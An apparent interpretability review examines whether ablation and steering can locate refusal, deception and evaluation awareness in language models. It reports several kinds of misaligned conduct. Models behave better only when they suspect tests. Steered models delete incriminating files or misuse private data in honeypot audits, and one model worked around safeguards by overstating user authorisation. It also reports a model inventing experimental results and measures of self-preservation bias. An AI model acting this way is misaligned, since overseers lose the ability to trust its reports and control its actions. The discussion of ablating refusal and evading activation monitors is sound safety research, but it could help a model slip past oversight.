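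The experiment's design limits what it can show about where refusal is produced. The random neurons had changed less during safety training, so copying their activations altered the model less. The safety training could only rescale activations in the MLP layers, so the differences between the two versions had to originate there. Training that could change every weight might have put them elsewhere. The copied activations also depend on everything the safety-trained model computed in earlier layers, so some neurons may only pass on a result from those layers.

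Chen and colleagues found that many of the neurons important for safety were also important for helpfulness. Giving these neurons the activations they had after training for helpfulness made the model less safe. This suggests that safety depends on the pattern of activity across shared neurons, and that calling them a separate safety module would be misleading.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller set, averaging 88 neurons per model. They rejected zero ablation as off-distribution and instead replaced each neuron's activation with its average over harmless requests, so they tested what happens when a neuron signals that the request is harmless. They compared each candidate with 300 control neurons. They then held the first group they found at its harmless average and searched twice more for backups. The first search had found only 38 to 78 percent of the final set.

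The effect varied greatly between models. On a separate set of harmful requests, ablating the neurons lowered refusals from 93 to 6 percent in Qwen3-VL-2B but only from 98 to 90 percent in Qwen3.5-9B, so these neurons can't fully explain refusal in the second model. The replacement probably kept the activations close to their natural range, since the overall size of the activations barely changed. But the planted-pathway experiments showed that a state can look natural and still produce its effect by an unusual route.

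The same search with harmful images and a neutral instruction found at most nine neurons, and ablating them had no consistent effect on new images. But ablating the neurons found with text lowered refusals of harmful images by 20 points on average. The models seem to refuse images partly through components that also handle harmful text.

### Detecting harm, refusing and writing coherent text

If ablating part of a model reduces refusals, that part may detect harm, trigger a refusal once the model has detected harm, or be needed for coherent text of any kind. The following tests should distinguish these roles.

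| Test | Detects harm | Triggers refusal | Needed for coherent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the ablated model whether a request is harmful | it can't tell | it can tell | it answers all questions badly |
| Give it requests that it refuses for lack of information | it still refuses | it stops refusing | its replies break down |
| Record the part on harmful requests that the intact model answers | active | inactive | active, as on any text |

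A component's role in producing coherent text is the easiest to test. Li and colleagues found that ablating the neurons they studied changed perplexity by at most 7.4 percent. They also ablated whole sets of directions that separate harmful from harmless text in Qwen2.5-VL. Removing 100 directions lowered refusals by 7 points. Removing 500 lowered them by 27 points but raised perplexity nearly twelvefold, so the larger fall is weak evidence about refusal.

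Harm and refusal are harder to separate because they usually occur together. Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and they acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger". When they added it to a model that was answering a question about the benefits of yoga, the model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This is only one reply, but it suggests that the direction made the request seem harmful and didn't just trigger a refusal.

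Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by labelling requests based on what the model did. But they kept only the harmful requests it refused and the harmless requests it answered, so harm and refusal still coincided in every example. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on a similar contrast, so the high estimate during reasoning may show that the models recognised harm, not that they intended to refuse.

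Harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses can help separate detecting harm from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the request and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Some prompts suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Joad and colleagues cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who similarly distinguish detecting harm from carrying out the refusal. Joad and colleagues also found that some refusals of harmless but unsuitable requests survived ablation of the safety direction, which is also consistent with that direction being partly about harm.

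Even a part that triggers refusal may control only its wording. To check this, Li and colleagues counted refusals both with a list of stock phrases such as "I cannot" and with another model that judged whether each answer was a refusal. They divided the fall in judged refusals by the fall in stock phrases, and the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across the ten models. In the model with the lowest ratio, only about nine actual refusals disappeared for every 100 stock phrases that did, so the neurons mostly produced the usual wording. This may be partly because the neurons were chosen by their effect on the probability that an answer would begin like a standard refusal.

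## Can ablation locate deception, or a model's awareness that it is being tested?

A model deceives when it gives someone a false impression even though its activations contain the truth. It is evaluation-aware when it treats its situation as a test. Developers want to know which components produce each, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass its safety checks and still do harm in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

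A one-line request is enough to trigger refusal, but serious deception is rare, so testing whether an ablation reduces it takes many runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If a model deceives in 1 percent of runs and an ablation halves that rate, a researcher needs about 4,700 runs with the ablation and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the starting rate is 0.01 percent, the researcher needs about 470,000 runs of each kind. By comparison, about 20 runs of each kind would be enough to detect an ablation that cut refusals from 90 to 45 percent.

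Deception also tends to depend on a long context. An agent may read dozens of emails and take many steps before it has anything to hide, so the relevant information is spread over thousands of tokens. Two runs soon diverge, so their token positions no longer line up for patching.

Matched inputs for deception are also hard to write. In the indirect object task, changing one name changes the answer and little else. A matched input for deception would have to change the model's intention but not the facts or the opportunity, and no word in the prompt stands for the intention. Suspicion of a test is somewhat easier to vary, because a line in the prompt can tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one such line to a task on which models often cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."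 Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57 and 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative. The line also mentions that behaviour is being measured, which might improve conduct by itself.

Even prompt changes with no relevant meaning can alter a model's answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, appended random tokens to eight questions and put them to four models that had become broadly misaligned through narrow training. On a 100-point scale of how harmful the answers were, the average spread between versions of the same question was 52 to 74 points. So a researcher comparing a prompt that suggests a test with one that doesn't needs several neutral rewordings of each.

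### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Because matched inputs are scarce, developers have mostly worked with directions. In an early example, reported in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic chose 14 vectors that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, for example one stating that the assistant is being tested and one stating that it is talking with a user. The researchers pushed the model's activations away from each vector at every token and observed its behavior.

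The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, staged situations in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before an audit. More than 80 percent of the time, the unaltered model wrote that it might be in a test.

| Condition | Misaligned actions on the honeypot prompts |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| One awareness vector suppressed | mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| One of ten random features suppressed | 0% |
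| Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, unaltered | about 11% |

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors also made the model mention tests significantly less often. The random features reduced this too, but by less.

Chance probably doesn't explain the largest effects, even though they are the largest from 14 vectors, because none of the ten random features produced a misaligned action. Chance could explain the smallest effects, since 1 percent is one prompt. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the ten awareness features, but it did not standardise the lengths of the four vectors from contrasting prompts, so the control doesn't show what a random vector of their length would do.

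The effect depended heavily on the situation. On 50 prompts that invite the model to sabotage research, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, meaning one or a few runs. On a test about financial crimes, misaligned actions stayed at zero. A version of the model from earlier in training was more sensitive to suppression, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypot prompts sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement in the model's behaviour during training.

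Loss of ability is a serious alternative explanation here, even though the measured behaviour increased. A damaged model may fail to consider whether an action is wrong. In one honeypot run with a vector suppressed, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic notes that this is unusual for natural misbehaviour in these scenarios and that the intervention may have degraded the model's reasoning. In another run, from a separate set of simulated audits, the model used private data and wrote that doing so violated the stated policy. It evidently understood the rule, so a failure to notice it can't explain that case.

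Anthropic set the strength of the push by trial and error to avoid garbled output, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. This removes the worst damage, but the model could still write fluently while reasoning less carefully. A test of ordinary reasoning at the same strength would have helped detect that.

### Pushing along a direction is not the same as ablating it

These experiments are usually discussed together with ablations, but they delete nothing. If $v$ is the awareness vector and $\alpha$ the strength, the intervention is

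$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the projection on $v$ is 30 in an obvious test and 10 in ordinary use. Subtracting 15 changes these to 15 and −5. The difference of 20 remains, so later layers could still tell the two situations apart. Mean ablation would erase the difference by setting the projection to a constant. The subtraction is deliberate spoofing, because it works by inserting a signal that the situation is less like a test.

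Such a push may be the right choice for a developer who wants to know how the model would behave if it mistook a test for real use, because a well-chosen push imitates that belief. But the result depends on the strength of the push. In the example, a push of 15 leaves the projection for the test above its normal value for ordinary use, and a push of 40 takes it to −10, a value it may never have reached otherwise.

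The vectors may also represent more than awareness of being tested. Anthropic raises the possibility that its vectors combine awareness with ethics, so that suppressing them would weaken both, but considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that added vectors to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model. Features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as features related to scheming. If adding a "scheming" vector changes awareness, that is therefore weak evidence that scheming in particular is involved.

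Anthropic also looked for a link in natural behaviour. It had the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 answer each of the 100 honeypot prompts ten times, and recorded how active four of the awareness features were. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. Because Anthropic didn't intervene on the model, a hidden pathway can't have produced this result. It supports a small role for these features in ordinary runs, though awareness represented by other features could play a larger one.

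### What happened in later models

Anthropic improved the control for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. It used contrasting prompts to make three vectors, for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It also made the control vectors from contrasting sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These are better comparisons than random features because they were made in a similar way to the vectors under study.

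The researchers added each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of the activations in the middle layer. They found this was about the strongest push that kept strange output negligible. The changes add up across layers, so the total displacement in late layers may be considerably larger.

Suppressing the vectors made Mythos Preview mention tests less and misbehave moderately more in simulated audits. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Average scores for deceiving users rose slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The altered model still misbehaved less overall than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Mythos Preview had been hiding a strong tendency to deceive whenever it suspected a test, its deception scores would probably have risen more. But the experiment can't rule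 out such a tendency, because the suppression may have been incomplete and the researchers used an early version of the model.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models favour their own survival when they should be judging impartially. Ablating a direction for evaluation awareness in two models didn't increase their self-preservation, which counts against the idea that they had been hiding it from the testers. But both had less awareness to suppress than Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned being tested in 42.6 percent of runs, the most of any model. The researchers couldn't steer that model, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether its low self-preservation score is genuine.

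More recent reports rely more on reading awareness from the activations. Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment for Claude Mythos 5, according to the model's *System Card* (June 2026). For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals included no suppression experiment and relied on natural language autoencoders, pairs of networks that turn an activation into a description in words and back. The descriptions often mentioned graders or tests when the model's text did not.

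In some runs, the model internally treated its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway, which complicates the assumption that awareness of being tested improves behaviour. If awareness makes a model more careful in some situations and more reckless in others, suppressing it could change many individual runs while leaving the average rate of misbehaviour the same. To detect this, researchers would need to report changes in both directions.

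Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the model's system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on its behaviour. The objection is fair, because a judge who reads descriptions of activations can tell only that awareness and a choice occurred together. Finding out whether the choice would have been different without that awareness requires an intervention.

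### Directions for emergent misalignment

Training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misaligned in unrelated conversations. This is called emergent misalignment. It suits ablation experiments better than natural deception because researchers can produce it on demand and compare the model before and after training.

Two 2025 studies suggested that emergent misalignment has a simple internal cause. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The resulting directions were similar across models trained on different harmful datasets, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8, and intervening along them could induce or reduce misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find "misaligned persona" features, which they could also use to steer the behaviour.

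Li and colleagues tested whether such a direction carries over to differently trained models. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the direction from training on bad medical advice had an average similarity of 0.77 with the one from risky financial advice, but −0.04, or almost perpendicular, with the one from insecure code. The format of the training data explains part of this difference. In a Qwen model, the direction for bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with the one for unpopular aesthetic preferences, but −0.12 when the researchers rewrote those preferences as code. The high similarities in earlier work may therefore partly reflect datasets that all consist of people asking for advice.

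They then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice.

| Direction ablated | Misaligned, coherent answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the same model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Ablating the model's own direction removed about 70 percent of the misalignment, but ablating the other direction more than tripled it. A developer who found a misalignment direction in one model and ablated it in another could make the second model considerably worse.

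Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned here, so incoherence from lost ability could explain the fall to 1.30 percent but not the rise to 15.28 percent. Using the fall as evidence of a located mechanism would require a separate count of coherent answers.

The cause of the rise in misalignment is less clear. The directions are nearly perpendicular, so ablating one hardly changes the projection onto the other. If the researchers set the projection onto the ablated direction to zero, as is usual, they may have removed a constant that the model's remaining safeguards depended on. Setting the projection to its average on aligned answers instead would test this explanation, and ablating random directions would show whether any disturbance of this kind raises misalignment. The comparison includes neither test, so it shows that the direction doesn't transfer but doesn't establish what the direction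 does.

Even similar directions wouldn't establish a common location, since different components can write the same direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines this problem in three separately trained versions of a small Qwen model. It considers separately whether the same attention heads appear in each version, whether those heads affect behaviour, and whether they do the same job.

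Emergent misalignment also varies between training runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the training on insecure code with 12 open models and several random seeds, and only two models became misaligned consistently. A direction found after one run may therefore be specific to that run, so a claim about the model needs evidence from several runs.

### Planted behaviours as a source of known answers

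When an ablation points to the source of natural deception, researchers have no known right answer to check it against. One remedy is to use a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have the behaviour they want to study. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the model outputs a marker whose frequency tracks whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Counting the markers makes awareness easy to measure, even when the model never mentions it in words.

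Adding a sentence to the prompt changed the marker more than steering the activations did. Stating that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and stating that it wasn't brought the rate close to zero. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. If the best vector changes awareness less than one sentence does, a small change in behaviour after suppression in the system cards' experiments may mean that the vector captured only part of the model's awareness.

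Researchers can also use planted behaviours to score methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, scored automated auditors on whether they could work out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model. Auditors that could read the model's activations in words did better than those that couldn't. This tests whether an auditor can identify a behaviour. Scoring ablation methods would also require knowing which components produce the behaviour, and training it into a model doesn't reveal that.

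Liu and Chen had this knowledge because they built their planted pathways by hand. Researchers might be able to do something similar for deception by letting training change only a few chosen components, then checking whether zero, mean and resample ablation each find them. This test would still be imperfect, because the chosen components might only read a signal of an opportunity to deceive, one that earlier components already computed before the training. An ablation that pointed to those earlier components wouldn't be wrong.

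A method that passed such a test could still fail on deception that arose in ordinary training. Planted behaviours usually come from a short period of training on consistent examples with a clear trigger, which would tend to produce one strong signal that is easy to separate from the rest. Researchers also have the model from before that training as an almost perfect comparison. Deception that arose over long and varied training might instead use components that also serve honest tasks, such as keeping track of what another person knows, and it might have backups. Planted behaviours are therefore better for rejecting a method than for approving one, because an ablation that can't find a planted behaviour is unlikely to find one that arose without being planted.

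### Less deception, or less ability?

In a hypothetical experiment, a model manages investments for a company and then writes a report for its manager. In some runs it makes a forbidden trade and hides it. A researcher then ablates one component of the model and repeats the runs.

| Outcome in 1,000 runs (invented) | Intact | Component ablated | If concealment had turned into honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
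| Finishes and conceals a trade | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Finishes and reports honestly | 600 | 400 | 700 |
| Doesn't finish | 200 | 500 | 200 |

The ablation halved the rate of deception, from 20 to 10 percent, but it also cut task success from 80 to 50 percent. Honest reports became rarer too, which suggests that the ablation did not simply stop the model from concealing trades, because the model should then have written more of them.

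The model can conceal a trade only if it reaches the report. The intact model finished 800 runs and concealed a trade in 200 of them, or 25 percent. The ablated model finished 500. If the ablation had affected only its ability to finish, we would expect it to conceal a trade in 25 percent of those runs, or 125, but it did so in 100. Concealment therefore fell by 100 runs, and lost ability could explain 75 of them. The other 25 are doubtful evidence that the ablation reduced deception, because the ablated model may finish mainly the easy tasks, which offer less reason to break the rules.

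Further measurements could separate the two explanations.

| Measurement | Located mechanism | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the ablation until task success returns to 80 percent | deception stays lower | deception returns |
| Ablate other components that also cut task success to 50 percent | deception falls less | deception falls as much |
| Tell the model to bluff in a card game | it bluffs as well as before | it bluffs badly |
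| Copy the component's activation from deceptive runs into honest ones | more deception, equal task success | no increase in deception |

If the model still bluffs in the card game when asked, it has kept the skills that deception requires, so the ablation probably affected its tendency to deceive. If it bluffs badly, the ablated component might contribute to any kind of deception, or to planning in general. Testing the model on an honest task of similar difficulty, such as explaining what each player knows, would help to decide between these two explanations.

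Deception requires the model to have the truth available, so an ablation could eliminate deception by removing that information, which would be worse than failing to eliminate it. Anthropic describes a coding session in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed that one strategy had won "in my runs", although it had run nothing, and the descriptions of its activations included the statement that it had invented the experiment. If a researcher ablated whatever carried that information, the model might make the same false claim without representing it as false. It would no longer be deceptive by the usual definition, and a monitor that reads activations would not detect a problem. The researcher should therefore count false statements as well as deceptive ones.
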